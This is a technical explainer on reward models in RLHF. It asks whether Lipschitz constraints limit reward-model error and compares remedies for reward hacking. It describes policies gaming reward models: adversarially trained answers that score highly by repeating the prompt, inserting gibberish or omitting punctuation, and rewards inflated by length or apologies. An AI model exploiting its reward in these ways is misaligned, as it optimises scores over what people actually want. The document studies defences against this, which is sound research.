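A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard loss, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse in *When Distance Distracts*, comes from the Bradley–Terry model. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

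$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = s\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $s$ is the sigmoid function. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

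GAD's discriminator uses the same formula, with teacher and student answers in place of preferred and rejected ones. The loss depends only on score differences and does not limit their size. If a reward model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss.

Developers then usually freeze the reward model and train a policy $\pi$ to maximise its score. The objective, as *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives it, includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model $\pi_{ref}$:

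$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

A GAN's discriminator can correct its errors as it trains, but a frozen reward model's errors remain and can be exploited, as GAD's student exploited a frozen discriminator.

The two arguments for limiting a discriminator's slope do not apply to a fixed reward model. Because the reward model does not change while the language model trains, the two networks cannot cycle in response to each other. The language model's update also does not use the slope of the score with respect to the text. Any benefit would have to come from making the reward model more accurate on answers outside its training data.

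### How smoothness limits the error

Suppose a true reward $r^*$ measures what people actually want. Let $L$ and $L^*$ be the Lipschitz constants of the learned and true rewards. Take an answer $y$ at a distance $d$ from the nearest training example $y_0$, where the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The error at $y$ is then at most

$$|r(y)-r(y_0)| + |r(y_0)-r^*(y_0)| + |r^*(y_0)-r^*(y)| \;\le\; \varepsilon + (L+L^*)\,d$$

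With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = L^* = 1$, the error is at most 1.1 at $d = 0.5$ and at most 10.1 at $d = 5$. If good and bad answers typically differ by a few points, only the first bound is useful. Without a constraint, $L$ might be 100, which would raise the bound at $d = 0.5$ to 50.6.

An error bound also limits how much harm optimisation can do. Suppose the error is at most $E$ on every answer that the policy could write. If $a$ is the truly best answer and $b$ is the one with the highest learned reward, then

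$$r^*(a) \le r(a)+E \le r(b)+E \le r^*(b)+2E$$

The answer the policy chooses is therefore at most $2E$ worse than the best one. This bound is 2.2 points if every answer lies within 0.5 of the training data, but 20.2 points if some lie as far as 5 away.

Tightening the constraint has diminishing returns. Even a completely flat reward, with $L = 0$, leaves an error of up to $L^*d$, because the true reward changes while the learned one does not. A very flat reward model would also fit its training data badly, which raises $\varepsilon$.

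A second result, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats excessive steepness as a sign of error. If two answers are at most $\delta$ apart, their true rewards can differ by at most $L^*\delta$. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes two answers this close whose learned rewards differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is greater than $L^*\delta$. Then the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

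$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L^*\delta)\big)^2\,p$$

For $K = 2$, $L^*\delta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013. Both results assume that the true reward is smooth in the chosen distance.

### Are the exploitable errors near the data?

The constraint helps most if policies exploit the reward model's errors close to its training data, but most of the evidence suggests that they exploit errors further away. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies errors on answers outside the training distribution as a primary cause of reward hacking.

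Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models by training a policy to write answers that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. For comparison, they used TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms and so stays close to the original answer. Human judges confirmed that 79–100% of the trained policy's attacks fooled the target, compared with 13–20% of TextFooler's. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

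The attacking policy was rewarded for unusual answers, so this experiment shows that distant errors exist, but not that ordinary policies reach them first. When Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for too long, many of its answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

Their defence adds about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the training data as rejected answers and trains a new reward model. In the bound, this reduces $d$ without changing $L$. It works like a slow version of a GAN's discriminator updates, because the new reward model learns from the answers that exploited the old one. After two rounds, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

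### When a small edit reverses the meaning

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving almost all of its words the same. The true reward may therefore differ greatly between texts that are close under any distance that compares them word by word.

A Lipschitz constraint forces the reward model to make errors when two inputs are close together but their true rewards are far apart. For example, "It is now safe to enter" and "It is not safe to enter" differ by one word, so they are 1.41 apart if token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. A reward model with $L = 1$ can give them rewards that differ by at most 1.41. If their true rewards differ by 4, the model must be wrong by at least 1.29 about one of them.

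One reply is to measure distance in a space that reflects meaning. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the language model's hidden states, but results from Xie and colleagues suggest that this does not solve the problem. They measured how far apart reward models place the two answers in each pair of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The closest pairs were in the reasoning category, where one logical mistake can make an otherwise identical answer worthless.

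The final layer shows why closeness matters. Most reward models compute $r = w^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the last hidden state, so

$$|r(y_w) - r(y_l)| \le \|w\|\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

If two hidden states are 0.1 apart and $\|w\| = 1$, the Bradley–Terry probability can't exceed 0.525, however clear the human preference is. A probability of 0.9 requires a score difference of 2.2 and therefore a slope of 22. The earlier layers could learn to move the two hidden states apart, but a constraint on the whole network would also limit this separation.

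Xie and colleagues also found that close pairs get too little training even without a constraint. The gradient that updates $w$ has length $(1-P)\,\|h_w-h_l\|$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the human choice. If a reward model is equally wrong about two pairs, one 0.1 apart and the other 10 apart, the close pair's gradient is 100 times smaller. Their NormBT method divides each pair's loss by its distance and multiplies it by a running average of the distances. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. They did not measure the reward's slope, but training more strongly on close pairs would tend to make the reward steeper between them, the opposite effect to a Lipschitz constraint.

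Reward models are too steep between some other answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8. A Lipschitz constraint would shrink the unwanted gap between the two correct answers, but it would also shrink any gap between correct and incorrect ones.

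Their remedy replaces the continuous score with steps. The algorithm scores each answer repeatedly with random units of the network switched off, uses the variation to estimate the model's uncertainty, and groups answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. All answers in a group get the same reward. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on the stepped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and often much better. Because the stepped reward jumps between groups, it has no small Lipschitz constant.

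### A reward can be smoothly wrong

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every extra token. Its slope with respect to length is small, but an answer with 1,000 unnecessary tokens gains 10 points. A Lipschitz constraint does not prevent this error, because the score changes gradually.

Such biases are common. On a hard benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.488 between answer length and the score of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The correlation was 0.123 for its own model, which builds the reward from a sparse set of factors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes letting the reward model adapt to the policy's hidden states during training, which again resembles a discriminator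 more than a smoother fixed reward.

A tighter constraint would reduce the reward that each extra token can add, but it would also reduce the reward available for real improvements. Under GRPO, a uniform reduction has no effect.

### The nearest tests on reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of adversarial training on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. One of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), is closely related to a gradient penalty. It shifts the token embeddings $E$ by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model on both the original and the shifted embeddings. For a small maximum shift $\rho$,

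$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{BT}(E+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{BT}(E) + \rho\,\|\nabla_E\,\mathcal{L}_{BT}(E)\|$$

PGD therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Unlike R1, it has almost no effect on pairs that the model already separates widely, because the loss is nearly flat there.

The test used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three rejected ones. An attack edited a rejected answer up to 512 times and succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the good one. The table gives success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

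| Reward model training | Random character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

PGD raised the number of edits needed for a successful attack by 31–51% but rarely prevented one. This fits the error bound, because if each edit changes the score less, an attack needs more edits but can still succeed with enough of them. PGD left average accuracy on ordinary preference tests unchanged at 63.3%. Training on real token swaps protected the model better than PGD, perhaps because PGD's shifted embeddings do not correspond to any text.

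Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models, but only against the ordinary version and the combined one, which includes PGD, random edits, token swaps and inserted sentences. With 8-billion-parameter models, an AI judge preferred answers from policies trained with the combined version in about 46% of comparisons and answers from those trained with the ordinary one in 39–43%. The rest were ties. The policies trained with the combined version also drifted less from their starting model. The improvement is small but real, and how much of it came from PGD is unknown.

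Another recent method also deals with small changes, but to the reward model's weights. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked how much the last layer's weights $w$ would have to change before an answer's advantage changed sign. If $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group average, and $\bar h$ is the group's average hidden state, the smallest such change is

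$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

Their algorithm gives less weight to answers with a small $\Delta_j$. An advantage of 1 at a distance of 2 gives $\Delta_j = 0.5$, while the same advantage at a distance of 10 gives 0.1. In most of their tests, the resulting policies had the highest win rate of the methods compared. But $\Delta_j$ is also the slope of the reward between the answer and the group average, so the algorithm gives more weight to answers where the reward is steep, and its success is not evidence for making rewards flatter.

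*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises changes in the score from one token of an answer to the next, which reduced noise in the predictions at individual tokens. Unlike a Lipschitz constraint, this penalty does not limit how much the final scores of two similar answers can differ.

To test the Lipschitz remedies directly, researchers could train reward models on the same preferences, some with improved spectral normalisation, some with a penalty on frozen embeddings, and some with neither. They would then need to rescale the models' scores to the same spread before training a policy against each one. Otherwise, a constraint could appear to help merely because it shrank the reward.

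### Gradient regularisation flattens a different function

The gradient regularisation that Ackermann and colleagues proposed in February 2026 sounds like a gradient penalty for reward models, but it leaves the reward model unchanged. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ for its expected reward, the policy maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

The penalty favours policies whose expected reward changes little when their weights change. It does not limit how steeply the reward changes from one answer to another. Suppose a policy with a single weight $\phi$ chooses between two answers, and picks the first with probability $q = s(\phi)$. If their rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the gradient is

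$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = q(1-q)(r_1-r_2)$$

At $q = 0.99$ and a reward difference of 10, the gradient is 0.099. At $q = 0.5$ and a difference of 1, it is 0.25. The objective is flatter in the first case although the reward difference is ten times larger.

Ackermann and colleagues connect the two kinds of flatness in theory, but only when the reward is smooth and the policy chooses continuous actions with normally distributed noise. They acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define and that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

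Gradient regularisation worked well on language models. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained to follow instructions had a win rate against reference answers of 59.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In another test, the reward was a small language model's score for answers to school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% without regularisation, but reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In one of the smaller runs, reward hacking coincided with a rise in the policy's gradient. These results support flatness in the policy's weights, but they do not test a Lipschitz constraint on the reward.

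### Remedies with better evidence

A bounded reward limits what a policy can gain from an error at any distance from the training data. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each answer with a reference answer $y_{ref}$ from the starting model:

$$r_{PAR} = s\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{ref})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a policy is 5 points above the reference, gaining another 5 by exploiting an error adds only 0.007 to its reward.

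PAR caps the size of the reward but not its slope. It multiplies the reward model's slope by $r_{PAR}(1-r_{PAR})$, which is 0.25 when the answer and the reference have the same score. If the reward model is very steep, the PAR reward is still very steep near the reference score.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model.

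| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% |
| Dividing by the running standard deviation after centring | 0.03% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| L2 regularisation of the reward model | 0.0% |
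| ODIN | 0.0% |

*ODIN* (2024) trains one output of the reward model to follow length and another to ignore it, and uses only the second as the reward. This greatly reduced the correlation with length in its own tests, but in this comparison the policy trained with it gave answers four times as long as the starting model's. Clipping limits the reward at each moment but also failed, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean as the policy finds higher scores. The raw reward led to almost total failure here, so the differences between methods could be smaller in an easier setting.

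PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR works partly by stabilising PPO's value function, which GRPO doesn't have. PAR still changes GRPO's updates because it changes the relative spacing of the rewards. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 above the reference give advantages of −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41 without PAR, and −1.27, 0.09 and 1.18 with it.

Information bottlenecks are meant to remove irrelevant features rather than limit extreme scores. The reward model compresses each answer into a short code, and training favours codes that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they carry. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also constrains the policy in the space of these codes during training, which leaves it more freedom than a KL penalty on every token. Compression could remove features that a Lipschitz constraint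 leaves in place. But if people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, length would help predict their choices, and training would favour keeping it.

The third approach preserves what the language model knew before it became a reward model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original text-generating layer alongside the new reward layer and trained both on the same hidden states:

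$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{text}$$

In the version that worked best, $\mathcal{L}_{text}$ trains the model to generate the preferred answers. With 40,000 training pairs, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a test with different kinds of prompts and answers. The larger gain on unfamiliar data matters because the error bound is weakest there.

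Yang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and measured their quality with a larger "gold" reward model that was not used to train them. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the learned reward kept rising. With regularised hidden states, both rose together. Fu and colleagues' comparison does not include this method or an information bottleneck, so it does not show how either performs against PAR. PAR changes only the reward model's output, so developers could combine it with either method.
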